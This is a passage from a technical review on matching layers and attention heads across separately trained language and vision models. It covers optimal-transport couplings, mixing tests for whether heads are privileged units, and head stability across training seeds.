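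A layer may also need to be matched with more than one layer in the other model. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict one language model's hidden states from another's, for 42 ordered pairs of models. The network learns how much each source layer should contribute to each target layer. Its prediction was closer to the correct prompt's hidden state than to any other prompt's in 81% to 85% of cases, compared with 69% to 76% when the layer matching was fixed by relative depth. Each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers, and results were much worse when only the strongest source layer could contribute.

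This measure is not very sensitive to the choice of layers. Sudakov and colleagues also tried pairing layers backwards from the output, which leaves the deeper model's first layers without partners. For Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, which have 28 and 16 layers, that rule pairs the smaller model's first layer with layer 13 of the larger one. But across all mappings from larger to smaller models, pairing from the output did as well as relative depth, both at 76%.

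### Searching for the best counterpart

Each layer of one model can instead be matched to the layer of the other with the lowest cost. Starting from model A leaves B2 unmatched, but starting from model B pairs B2 with A1. Every layer of one model could also be matched to the same layer of the other.

One could ignore layers and compare every head in one model with every head in the other, as Bali and colleagues do in a cross-layer map for language models. Comparing GPT-2 small with a model that has 24 layers of 16 heads requires 55,296 comparisons, and the highest scores rise by chance as the number of comparisons grows. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* measures this effect for whole layers. In simulated models with random, unrelated layers, the best CKA score between two models was higher with 128 layers than with two. In real vision and language models, CKA similarity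 appeared to rise with language performance, but correcting for the search across layers and for layer width reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45.

A free search can also return matches that are inconsistent with each other. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. If the search matched model A's previous-token head to a head in layer 9 of model B, and model A's induction head to one in layer 5, both scores could be high, but the two heads in model B could not form the same circuit.

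### Keeping the layers in order

Order-preserving methods rule out such crossings. The best known is dynamic time warping, which was designed to compare sequences that unfold at different speeds. *Deep Declarative Dynamic Time Warping for End-to-End Learning of Alignment Paths* (2023) describes the original version as a search through the table of dissimilarities for the path with the lowest total. The path starts at the first layer of both models and ends at the last, and each step moves forward by one layer in one model or in both. In the example, the best path runs through A1–B1, A1–B2 and A2–B3, for a total of 0.5. Pairing B2 with A2 instead gives 0.6.

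Because the path has to include every layer, even a layer with no true counterpart is matched to some layer in the other model. One layer can also be matched to a long run of layers in the other model. *Breaking the Architecture Barrier* (2022), which uses a related method to transfer weights between networks, has to reduce the score per layer when several layers share one partner.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks*, allow the deeper network to skip layers instead. Their method gives each layer of the shallower network its own partner, keeps the order, and always pairs the first layers with each other and the last layers with each other. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cost of pairing layer $i$ of the shallower network with layer $j$ of the deeper one. The lowest total cost for the first $i$ and $j$ layers is then

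$$S(i,j) = \min\{\,S(i,j-1),\ S(i-1,j-1) + c_{ij}\,\}.$$

The first option skips layer $j$ and the second uses it. In the example, B2 stays unmatched, which would be right if B2 did something new, but wrong if A1 did the work of both B1 and B2.

All these methods assume that layer order is preserved, so an ordered alignment is not evidence for that assumption. Some make further assumptions. For example, *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks* (Bhattacharya, Kalsariya and Manwani, 2026) adds a penalty for skipping layers that grows with the difference in relative depth, which pulls the alignment towards the relative-depth rule. A strict order may also be wrong for heads. If two heads in neighbouring layers don't use each other's output, their order could differ between training runs.

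### Multi-level optimal transport

In *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, Shah and Khosla (2025) use transport costs to match layers but require every layer to take part equally. Their method, called hierarchical optimal transport in the first version of the paper, solves one transport problem inside another.

The inner problem sets the cost of each pair of layers. Both models process the same $T$ inputs, so every neuron has a list of $T$ activations. For layer $\ell$ of model A and layer $m$ of model B, the cost is

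$$C_{\ell m} = \min_{Q} \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}\,(1 - \rho_{ij}),$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ of one layer and neuron $j$ of the other, and the plan $Q$ gives all neurons in a layer equal mass, as in the transport of heads. This step follows *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), an earlier method by Khosla and Alex Williams.

The outer problem treats whole layers as the items to match. Model A has $L$ layers, model B has $M$, and the coupling $P$ is the cheapest way to spread one model's layers over the other's:

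$$\min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{\ell,m} P_{\ell m}\, C_{\ell m} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_m P_{\ell m} = \frac1L,\quad \sum_\ell P_{\ell m} = \frac1M.$$

Each layer of A must send out exactly $1/L$ of the mass, and each layer of B must receive exactly $1/M$, so no layer can be left out or take all the mass.

In the example, A1 and A2 each hold 1/2 of the mass, and B1, B2 and B3 each have room for 1/3. A1 fills B1 and has 1/6 left over. A2 fills B3 and also has 1/6 left over. Both remainders go to B2:

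| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The total cost is $0.1/3 + 0.3/6 + 0.4/6 + 0.1/3 \approx 0.18$. B2 is split equally between A1 and A2 although it fits A1 slightly better. If its costs were 0.05 and 0.75, making it almost a copy of A1, the best plan would still split it equally, because more of B2 could be matched to A1 only if less of B1 were. The split therefore depends mostly on the number of layers and reveals little about what B2 does. When two models have the same number of layers, the best plan is a one-to-one assignment.

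For an overall score, Shah and Khosla use the two couplings to reconstruct one model's activations from the other's. If $Y_m$ holds the activations of layer $m$ of model B, the reconstruction of layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat X_\ell = L \sum_m P_{\ell m}\, Y_m\, Q_{\ell m}^\top.$$

In the example, once the neurons are matched, the reconstruction of A1 is two thirds B1 plus one third B2. The score is the correlation between real and reconstructed activations on held-out inputs, averaged over neurons and then over layers. The order of the models doesn't affect the coupling, but the score can change depending on which model is reconstructed from the other.

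Neuron-by-neuron matching is a poor fit for the residual stream, whose coordinates are arbitrary. The rotation variant therefore fits an orthogonal matrix $R_{\ell m}$ for each pair of layers and uses the remaining error as the cost:

$$C_{\ell m} = \min_{Q,R}\ \lVert X_\ell R_{\ell m} - Y_m Q_{\ell m}^\top\rVert_F^2.$$

The method alternates between matching the neurons with the rotation fixed and using Procrustes analysis to fit the rotation with the matching fixed. Like pair-by-pair Procrustes, it doesn't test for a single change of coordinates. A good score also no longer means that individual neurons correspond, because a rotation can mix them freely.

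### What the experiments found

Shah and Khosla compared Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 language models on 2,552 sentences, and DINOv2 and ViT-MAE vision transformers on 20,000 photographs. They also compared brain scans of four people who viewed the same 1,000 images, treating seven regions of the visual cortex as layers and small volumes of brain tissue (voxels) as neurons. The table gives the average score over the pairs in each group. "Shuffled layers" assigns the rows of the coupling to the wrong layers, "top layer only" keeps each layer's strongest partner in the coupling, and "best match" pairs each layer with its most similar partner, regardless of how the other layers are paired.

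| | Multi-level | Shuffled layers | Top layer only | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (6 pairs) | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Vision models (10 pairs) | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Vision models with rotation | 0.70 | – | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Visual cortex (6 pairs) | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

For language models, the multi-level method beat best match on all six pairs. On Llama-3.2 1B and Qwen-2.5 3B, it scored 0.432 and best match scored 0.380. Little of this gain comes from using the correct layers, since shuffling them lowered the score by only 0.02 on average. The shuffled version still beat best match on four of the six pairs and the top layer alone on five. Blending several layers, even the wrong ones, apparently helps more than finding the right one. The bands that Sudakov and colleagues found may partly have the same cause.

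The brain scans are a better test, because we know in advance from anatomy which regions should correspond. In all six pairs of people, the multi-level coupling matched every region to the same region in the other person, and shuffling the regions nearly halved the score. Shah and Khosla also pooled all the regions so that any voxel could match any other. The scores fell to between 0.16 and 0.18, below the multi-level score for every pair.

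The multi-level method lost to best match on five of the ten vision pairs without rotation but won on all ten with it. With rotation, the top layer alone also kept nearly all of the score, so the choice of layers seems to matter here. But Shah and Khosla did not report a shuffled control for the rotation variant, and the best-match baseline had a serious defect.

The defect shows up in the hierarchy score, which measures how close a coupling is to the relative-depth diagonal. The score is one minus the average distance between matched layers, weighted by mass, with each model's layers numbered evenly from 0 to 1. A perfect diagonal scores 1, and a coupling that spreads every layer evenly over all the others scores about 0.65 for models of this size. Best match with rotation scored 0.50 on all ten vision pairs, which is exactly the score when every layer is matched to the other model's first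 layer, or every layer to its last. This likely happens because the rotation variant's measure of mismatch depends on the size of the activations, so one layer can be the closest match for all the others. The mass constraints prevent this collapse, which probably explains much of the gap between 0.70 and 0.45.

The multi-level coupling scored 0.83 to 0.96 on this measure for language models, compared with 0.59 to 0.93 for best match. For vision models, it scored 0.60 to 1.00 without rotation and 0.83 to 0.95 with it. Rotation substantially improved the two worst pairs but made six others slightly less orderly. The coupling was much less reliable between brains and vision models. With DINOv2 Giant and no rotation, shuffled layers did better than the real coupling for all four people.

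### What equal mass and similar neighbours can hide

Shah and Khosla stress that they impose no order on the layers, so an ordered coupling is a finding. However, its proportions follow from the method. If every layer in a model has equal mass, the only coupling that keeps the layers in order is the one that matches them by relative depth. The method therefore can't represent the correspondence that Wolfram and Schein found between Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B. Each Mistral layer has to take the mass of two and a half Llama layers, so the early layers can match one to one only if the coupling breaks the order somewhere else.

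Equal mass also forces false matches. Suppose B2 did something that model A never does, so that matching it to either A1 or A2 had a cost of 0.9. B2 would still receive a third of the mass, and the total cost would rise from 0.18 to 0.37. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) addresses this problem for neurons by moving only a fraction $s$ of the mass. With $s = 2/3$, B2 would stay unmatched and the cost would be 0.07.

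In one simulation by Kapoor and colleagues, the reference population had 100 neurons. One candidate contained all 100 plus 60 noise neurons, and the other had 100 neurons, only 80 of which were from the reference. Full matching gave the second candidate the higher score, 0.415 to 0.339, while partial matching correctly gave the first the higher score, 0.715 to 0.645. Kapoor and colleagues choose the fraction $s$ at the point where the cost curve bends most sharply. They applied the method to units within a layer or brain region, but the same change would work in the outer problem.

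A more basic worry is that neighbouring layers of a transformer are similar by construction, since each layer only adds to the residual stream. Suppose the streams of two models start from the same encoding of the text, end at the same prediction, and gradually blend from one to the other in between. Layers from the two models would be less similar the further apart they were in relative depth. The method would therefore return a clean diagonal, even though no intermediate layer did anything specific that could have a counterpart in the other model.

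Wolfram and Schein addressed part of this worry. Treating all pairs of layers as independent, they found a probability below one in a million, for every pair of models, that such similarity near the diagonal would arise by chance. They then repeated the test by resampling the similarity table in blocks of five by five layers, which preserves the similarity between neighbours but breaks up the diagonal. The largest probability rose to 0.005, so similarity between neighbouring layers doesn't fully explain the diagonal. But the blended models would pass this test too. Comparing what each layer adds to the stream, instead of the stream itself, would be more informative.

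### Using heads as the units

Heads have an advantage here because a head's output is one of those additions and doesn't automatically carry over the work of earlier layers. To use the multi-level method on heads, one would replace the correlation between neurons with one of the similarity scores for attention patterns or head outputs, and give each head in a layer equal mass. The inner problem would also take much less computing time, because that time grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of units, and a layer has perhaps a dozen heads but hundreds or thousands of neurons.

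Some parts of the method would need to change. A rotation could act on the coordinates of the head outputs, but not across heads, because that would mix the heads together. The cost of a pair of layers is also an average over heads, which would obscure individual matches. If two layers of 12 heads share one identical head and the other 11 pairs each cost 0.6, the layers cost 0.55, only slightly less than the 0.60 they would cost without the shared head. The outer problem might then couple these layers with others, leaving the two identical heads unmatched. All the heads in a layer must also follow the same layer coupling, even if one head's counterpart is two layers earlier and another's is three layers later.

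*Depth warping*, a looser scheme in *Contravariance Theory* (2026), compares the units of one layer with those in a window of layers in the other model. It also allows different units in the window to each match a different part of what one unit does. For a head with several functions, like the one Luger and colleagues found in Claude Haiku 3.5, the correct match might be a group of heads spread across neighbouring layers.

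Shah and Khosla applied multi-level transport only to neurons and voxels, and Sudakov and colleagues, who used it as a baseline, applied it to hidden states. The evidence for the method therefore concerns whole layers and does not show whether the heads inside the coupled layers correspond.

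## Are heads privileged units or arbitrary parts of a layer?

One way to test whether heads are privileged units is to mix the units of one model without losing information, and see whether they then agree less well with the other model's units. If agreement falls, the original units are privileged; if the mixtures do just as well, they are only one of many ways to divide the layer. This is a sharper test than measuring similarity between whole layers or averaging scores between individual heads, because two layers can be highly similar, and their heads can have a fairly high average score, even if the layers divide their work among heads differently.

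### The mixing test

In this example, models A and B each have two heads in some layer. Each head produces one number at each of four positions, to keep the arithmetic simple. The table shows model A's heads and two mixtures of them.

| Position | Head 1 | Head 2 | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

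The two heads are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Mixture 1 is their sum divided by $\sqrt2$, and mixture 2 is their difference divided by $\sqrt2$, which amounts to a rotation by 45 degrees. Adding and subtracting the mixtures recovers the heads up to scale, so the mixtures contain the same information.

If B's heads produce the same numbers as A's, each head of A correlates at 1.0 with its counterpart. The mixtures correlate with B's heads at $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ in absolute value. CKA for the whole layer is 1 either way, because rotations leave it unchanged.

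Now suppose that the division into heads is arbitrary, so that B's heads are A's heads rotated by a random angle. The best pairing would still have an average correlation of about 0.90, which looks like strong agreement, but rotating A's heads by another random angle would again give 0.90 on average. A high score for native heads (the ones the model actually has) therefore proves little unless the score drops when they are replaced by mixtures. Head-stability scores like those of Bali and colleagues compare only native heads, so they can't show whether heads are privileged units.

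### Why a mixture of heads is not itself a head

The structure of attention gives some reason to expect a drop. With $U_h = W_O W_V$ for head $h$, the layer adds

$$\sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, U_h x_j$$

to the residual stream at position $i$. If a head could have any attention pattern and any copying matrix, one could mix heads freely. For two heads, replace the patterns with

$$\tilde A^1 = \tfrac34 A^1 + \tfrac14 A^2, \qquad \tilde A^2 = \tfrac14 A^1 + \tfrac34 A^2,$$

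and the copying matrices with

$$\tilde U_1 = \tfrac32 U_1 - \tfrac12 U_2, \qquad \tilde U_2 = -\tfrac12 U_1 + \tfrac32 U_2.$$

The cross terms cancel, and the layer's output is the same as before.

A real head can't usually do this. Its pattern has to come from a softmax over dot products of queries and keys, which generally can't produce the average of two such patterns on every text. Its copying matrix also has to pass through a short vector. If that vector has 64 entries in each original head, $\tilde U_1$ will generally need one with 128. This fits the theorem Tran and colleagues restate, under which two attention layers that compute exactly the same function must have the same heads, up to reordering and within-head symmetries.

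However, separately trained models don't compute exactly the same function, and training might reach equally good solutions with different heads. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) gives the example of a small attention model with three heads, three features and inputs of a fixed form. Head $h$ multiplies feature $j$ by a coefficient $c_{hj}$, and the error depends only on the totals $w_j = \sum_h c_{hj}$. If the best total for one feature is 0.6, one training run could assign all of it to one head and another could assign 0.2 to each of the three. Both solutions would be optimal even though their heads would not match.

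By contrast, *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) gives conditions under which a learner who can choose the inputs freely can recover every head's parameters from the layer's responses alone. At first, the learner has one score per head for each input but doesn't know which head produced which score. Suppose two heads give scores of 2 and 5 on one input and 1 and 4 on another. Because the scores are additive, the learner can match them across inputs by testing the sum of the two inputs. Scores of 3 and 9 would mean that the head that produced the 2 also produced the 1, while two scores of 6 would mean that it produced the 4.

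So the same kind of layer can have heads that are fully determined or entirely arbitrary, depending on its inputs. Natural text and images are somewhere in between, and how much they determine the heads is an empirical question.

### Evidence from single neurons

Most of the experiments concern neurons, not heads. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams test whether separately trained networks develop similar individual neurons (the "convergent basis hypothesis") or share only their overall geometry (the "arbitrary basis hypothesis"). They gradually apply a random rotation $Q$ to one network's neurons, as $Q^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ going from 0 (native neurons) to 1 (fully mixed). At each step they match the rotated neurons to those of the other network by optimal transport.

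They ran the test on convolutional networks, which recognise images by applying small filters across them. Agreement was highest for the native neurons and declined steadily as the rotation grew, in both early and late layers. This held for networks trained from different seeds, with different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) and on different image collections. The effect is visible in the first layer of AlexNet, an older image-recognition network. Many of that layer's 64 filters detect edges, but after a random rotation hardly any recognisable edge detectors remain.

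Khosla and Williams suggest that the nonlinearity is responsible. Many networks use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero separately for each neuron. If the columns of the table above were neurons, ReLU would change the values at position 2 from (1, −1) to (1, 0). In the mixed description, the same point is (0, 1.41), which ReLU does not change. Rotating the neurons before the nonlinearity therefore changes what the layer computes, so training can favor some axes over others.

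*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to several kinds of brain data. The favoured axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same kind of sensory input.

A much larger study, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), compared MLP neurons across independently trained transformers. It counted "Rosetta neurons", pairs in which each neuron is the other's closest match by correlation. The language models ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and were run on about 10 million tokens of the same text. The vision models had up to 5 billion parameters. In both groups, the number of Rosetta neurons grew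 as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7.

Across the language models, the total number of neurons grew about fifty-fold, from 40,000 to 2 million. With those exponents, the number of shared neurons would grow 7 to 15 times, so their share of the total would fall to between a seventh and a third of its value in the smallest models.

Being each other's closest match is a loose criterion. If the scores were independent and random, about half of all neurons would have such a partner by chance. Real scores aren't independent, though, and Dravid and colleagues found only a marginal number of matches in untrained networks, with no systematic trend as size increased. The trend with size seen in trained networks also disappeared when they shuffled the pairing of inputs. Training clearly produces the shared neurons, but the study didn't test mixtures of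 neurons, so it doesn't show that individual neurons recur better than mixtures would.

The explanation Dravid and colleagues propose would apply to heads too. A model has more features to represent than it has neurons, so the most useful features get neurons nearly to themselves and the rest share. The most useful features will tend to be the same in two models, but there is no reason for the remaining ones to be combined in the same way. In line with this, the neurons that models had in common became more selective as models grew, while the others kept responding to a mix of features. If heads follow the same pattern, every model would have recognisable heads dedicated to a few important jobs, and the less important jobs would be bundled differently each time.

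### A small effect in the residual stream

No nonlinearity such as ReLU acts on the coordinates of the residual stream one at a time, so one would expect them to be arbitrary. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested this by matching Pythia-160M with 12 other language models. These included models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed, and Mamba models, which aren't transformers.

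De Varda and colleagues ran all the models on the same 627 sentences and averaged the residual stream over the tokens in each sentence. They used one set of sentences to pair each coordinate of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 for native coordinates and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and it was positive in all 12 pairs. The two Pythia models had the highest correlation, 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as it did for unrelated models.

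The effect is consistent but very small. More than 90% of the agreement remains after the rotation, so most of it can't depend on the particular axes. A few broad sentence properties that influence many coordinates at once would be enough to produce this agreement. Averaging over tokens may also have made it harder to detect coordinates that respond to single words.

De Varda and colleagues also trained a rotation to maximize agreement. On held-out sentences it did substantially better than the native coordinates for every model, so the models share a lot of structure that isn't aligned with those coordinates. In visual cortex and convolutional networks, the native axes are much closer to the best rotation. Shah and Khosla's results for vision transformers are similar to those for language models, since allowing a rotation between layers nearly doubled the average score.

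The small advantage of native coordinates also appears outside comparisons between models. Native coordinates predicted human brain responses to the sentences better than rotated ones did, and they lined up better with linguistic properties such as grammaticality and the emotional tone of words. Some of these recurring axes apparently have a meaning that people can name, though an axis can recur without one.

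Most of the advantage of native coordinates comes from training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed in seed, at five sizes and throughout training. Before training, the advantage was 0.003, not statistically distinguishable from zero. By the end it was 0.014, and most of the growth came after the first 30,000 of 143,000 steps. In the two largest sizes, the models' overall geometry became more similar throughout training, but agreement between individual coordinates peaked early, dropped and only partly recovered.

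### A theorem about minimal solutions

*Contravariance Theory*, by Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi, gives a theoretical reason to expect that heads should match when residual coordinates don't. It was unclear at the time whether transformers have any privileged units, and Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study by Kapoor and others as suggesting that they may not. The theory is named for the idea that the set of possible solutions shrinks as the task gets harder.

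The argument starts with ordinary networks that use ReLU or a smooth version of it. Two layers are weakly aligned if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) converts the activity of one into that of the other. They are strongly aligned if each unit of one corresponds to a single unit of the other, possibly rescaled. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, then every "used" unit in the first of those layers has its own counterpart in the other network. With ReLU, a unit is used if its value crosses zero somewhere on the task's inputs and it feeds into the next layer.

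The proof relies on the fact that ReLU bends at zero. A unit that follows head 1 in the earlier table would bend wherever head 1 crosses zero. A unit that follows mixture 1 would bend wherever the sum of the two heads crosses zero, which happens on different inputs. An affine map can stretch and tilt the activity, but it can't remove a bend or move it to other inputs. So if one network had mixtures where the other had the original units, their next layers would bend on different inputs and no affine map could align them.

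How many units have to match depends on the difficulty of the task. Let $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest number of used units in layer $\ell$ with which a network of this architecture can bring its error down to $\varepsilon$, and let $d_\ell$ be the number of units in the layer. For two networks that are exactly weakly aligned, the first of which reaches that error,

$$\text{share of units that match} \ \ge\ \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell}.$$

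If the task needs 80 used units and the layer has 100, at least 80% will have counterparts.

A second result requires weak alignment only at the end of the networks. If the layers are also minimal, strong alignment then spreads backwards from layer to layer, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering. A layer is minimal if it has no redundant units, so each unit's function can be distinguished from the others'. The result has exceptions, but they occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights.

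Yamins and Nayebi conclude that in transformers, weak and strong alignment are equivalent for MLP neurons and attention heads but not for the residual stream. Heads with a detectable effect on the task must match across the two models, up to symmetries within each head. The models' residual streams also align at every depth, but only through affine maps, so their individual coordinates need not correspond.

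This doesn't contradict the small effect that de Varda and colleagues measured, because the theorem is compatible with matching residual coordinates, although it gives no reason to expect them. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the matching may come from Adam, the usual method for updating a model's weights during training. Adam scales the update of each weight separately, so the direction of its steps depends on the choice of axes. Suppose that the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Plain gradient descent moves along the gradient whatever axes are used to describe it. Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so it moves along (1, 1) instead. If the axes were rotated so that the same gradient became (5, 0), Adam's first step would be along the gradient.

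The weights that connect MLP neurons to residual coordinates are among those that Adam adjusts in this way. If a coordinate receives most of its input from a few neurons, it may come to respond to the same things they do, and those neurons can recur across models. On this account, the residual stream is privileged only indirectly, through the MLP neurons, which would fit the small size of the effect. De Varda and colleagues did not test this explanation. One could test it by training the same model with an optimiser that treats all directions alike and checking whether the advantage of native coordinates disappears.

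### Do large trained models meet the conditions?

Trained transformers probably aren't minimal solutions, so the theorem probably isn't strong evidence for shared heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) notes that multi-head models often contain redundant heads that learn similar things. In the simplified attention model it analyses, the heads begin training unspecialised and then specialise in different parts of the signal one after another.

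Exact duplicates are the least serious problem for matching heads across models. The matching in the first theorem ignores the number of copies of each unit, so model A could have one copy of a head and model B three, and both would still have the same kind of head. Partial overlap is a more serious problem. If three heads share a function, as in the model with totals $w_j$, another training run can divide that function differently, and the heads in one run may have no counterparts in the other.

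Spare capacity also weakens the guarantee. If we apply the formula to heads, a layer of 12 heads in which the task requires only 5 would be guaranteed to share 5/12 of them, or 42%. A larger model trained on the same task has more heads, so the guaranteed share falls unless the task requires proportionally more of them. We would therefore expect the proportion of Rosetta neurons to shrink in larger models, as it does, although Dravid and colleagues attribute the decline to a shortage of neurons relative to features.

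Then there is the matter of exactness. Real models are never perfectly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi prove approximate versions as well. In the approximate version of zippering, an error $e_s$ at the final layer $s$ limits the misalignment at an earlier layer $r$:

$$\text{share of units without a match} \ \le\ \frac{1}{d_r}\left(\frac{G\, e_s}{1-\theta}\right)^2, \qquad G = L_r L_{r+1} \cdots L_{s-1}.$$

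Here $\theta$ is how close a match has to be, with 1 being perfect, and $L_\ell$ limits how much an error can grow going back through layer $\ell$. Suppose that each $L_\ell$ is 2, the layer has 1,000 units and a match has to reach 0.9. Going back ten layers can then multiply the squared error by about a million, and the bound is uninformative unless $e_s^2$ is below roughly 0.00001. If $e_s^2$ is larger than that, the heads or neurons might still match, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

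Yamins and Nayebi say that future work needs to check the minimality assumption and the assumption that training doesn't steer networks towards the exceptional weights. For large language models, the theory is best read as an argument about the heads a task can't do without. It gives a good reason to expect those heads to recur, but little basis for predicting whether others will.

### How to run the test on heads

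No study seems to have compared native attention heads with mixtures of heads, in either language or vision models. The closest evidence comes from model merging. Verma and Elbayad got a slightly lower loss barrier when the entries of head outputs had to stay within matched heads than when they could move freely between heads, but the standard errors were almost as large as the difference.

The experiment would run the same texts or images through two models trained from different seeds and record the vector $r_i$ that each head produces just before $W_O$. Each head's vectors would need to be transformed so that their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Otherwise, one head with very large outputs would dominate every mixture. De Varda and colleagues had a related problem with the first token of each sentence, which they excluded because its activations were so large in most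 models that they inflated the results.

In a layer of 12 heads with 64 entries each, one would then join the heads' vectors into a single vector of 768 entries, apply a random rotation to it and cut the result into 12 blocks of 64, the mixed heads. Together, they contain the same information as the native heads, and with adjusted output weights the layer would still add exactly the same vectors to the residual stream. One would match both the native and the mixed heads of the first model to the native heads of the second, using some of the data to choose the pairs and the rest to score them.

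CKA suits comparisons between individual heads because it ignores rotations within a head, which are arbitrary. If the two models had identical heads, and the heads within each model were uncorrelated, native heads would score 1.0. Each mixed head would contain about a twelfth of every native head and score around 0.08. Mixing would not change CKA between the whole layers. As a check, rotating the entries only within each head should leave every score unchanged.

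Scores based on attention patterns would need more care. In the earlier example, two heads each put 0.8 of their attention on the first token and agree about nothing else. The average of their patterns has a cosine similarity of about 0.985 with each of them. A native match would score 1.0, so mixing would seem to make almost no difference. With the first token removed, the similarity falls to 0.71. A very small drop can therefore mean that shared default attention dominates the score.

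A large drop could also mislead. Real heads may share general properties that mixtures lack, such as being nearly inactive on most tokens and very active on a few. Two unrelated heads might then resemble each other more than either resembles a mixture. One could control for this by also scoring real heads and mixtures against random partners, and counting only the extra drop among matched pairs. Running the same test on untrained models would show how much of the effect comes from the architecture alone. Redundant heads would make the drop smaller, because a mixture of two near-copies is close to the original, so it would help to report results for each head as well as the average.

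It would also be worth searching for the best-matching mixture, as de Varda and colleagues did for residual coordinates. If native heads scored far above random mixtures and nearly as high as the best one, the heads would be close to the units that the models share. If the best mixture scored much higher than the native heads, the models might share computations that each spreads over several heads, and the best-matching mixtures would show which heads to group. The same procedure works for vision transformers if both models divide the image into the same patches.

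## Do language models trained from different seeds learn the same heads?

Language models trained from different seeds learn some of the same heads. In the studies that have looked for them, a few kinds of head with simple, useful functions appeared in every training run, though not always in the same layer or number. Most heads have no obvious function, and the evidence about them is harder to interpret. Research on circuits seldom checks whether heads recur across seeds. According to *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how training shapes networks, most circuit analysis looks at a single model, often at a single point in its training.

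Bali and colleagues made the broadest comparison, training small GPT-style language models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these cover every combination of depth (2, 4 or 8 layers), number of heads (8 or 16 per layer), MLPs (with or without) and optimizer (Adam or AdamW). The other two are GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, trained with Adam and with AdamW. The models range from 7 million to 124 million parameters. Bali and colleagues trained each of the first 24 configurations 50 times and each version of GPT-2 small 5 times, for a total of 1,210 models. Runs of the same configuration differ only in their seed.

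### How the stability score works

One run serves as the anchor, $m$. Each of its heads is a candidate for matching with the heads in the same layer of another run, $n$. For head $i$ of the anchor and head $j$ of the other run, $s_{ij}(p)$ is the cosine similarity of their attention patterns on a prompt $p$. The next step averages this over a set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\bar s_{ij} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}} s_{ij}(p).$$

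The anchor head then gets the score of its best match in run $n$:

$$s_i^{(m,n)} = \max_j\, \bar s_{ij}.$$

Averaging over the other $N-1$ runs gives the head's stability:

$$S_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m} s_i^{(m,n)}.$$

Two heads can both have a stability of 0.70 for different reasons. One might have a best match of 0.70 in each of the other runs. The second might have an almost perfect counterpart (0.95) in half the runs and only a poor match (0.45) in the rest. Only the second is a head that some runs learn and others either don't learn or learn in a different layer.

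For most experiments, Bali and colleagues used 100 prompts written by ChatGPT. Each is an unfinished passage of 15 to 80 tokens, such as the start of a story, a recipe or a piece of code.

### The dip in the middle layers

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5, and the last layers were more stable again. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was at a relative depth of roughly 0.4 to 0.8, regardless of training method.

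Some of the growth with depth is expected, because the gap between the highest and lowest of eight numbers is usually larger than the gap between two. Random differences between layers would alone make the gap about two and a half times as large with eight layers as with two. But they would not consistently place the lowest score near the middle, so the dip needs another explanation.

Bali and colleagues tested whether the middle-layer heads had counterparts in other layers by letting each head match any head in the other run. Scores rose slightly, as expected with more candidates, but the dip remained. Most heads had their best match in the same layer, but the best matches for middle-layer heads were more often spread over neighbouring layers.

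Bali and colleagues also compared the heads within a single run, and the result complicates the interpretation of the dip. Heads in the early and late layers had attention patterns similar to those of other heads in their own layer, while heads in the middle layers were the most distinctive. If all the heads in a layer look alike, any of them will match any other well, so the best-match score will be high even if no head has a specific counterpart.

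Suppose that heads in layer 1 score 1.0 with their best match in the other run and 0.95 with a random head from the same layer of that run, while heads in layer 5 score 0.70 and 0.40. (The random-head scores are invented for the example.) Layer 1 has higher stability, but its best matches score only 0.05 higher than random heads, compared with 0.30 in layer 5. Layer 5 would therefore have better evidence of one-to-one counterparts.

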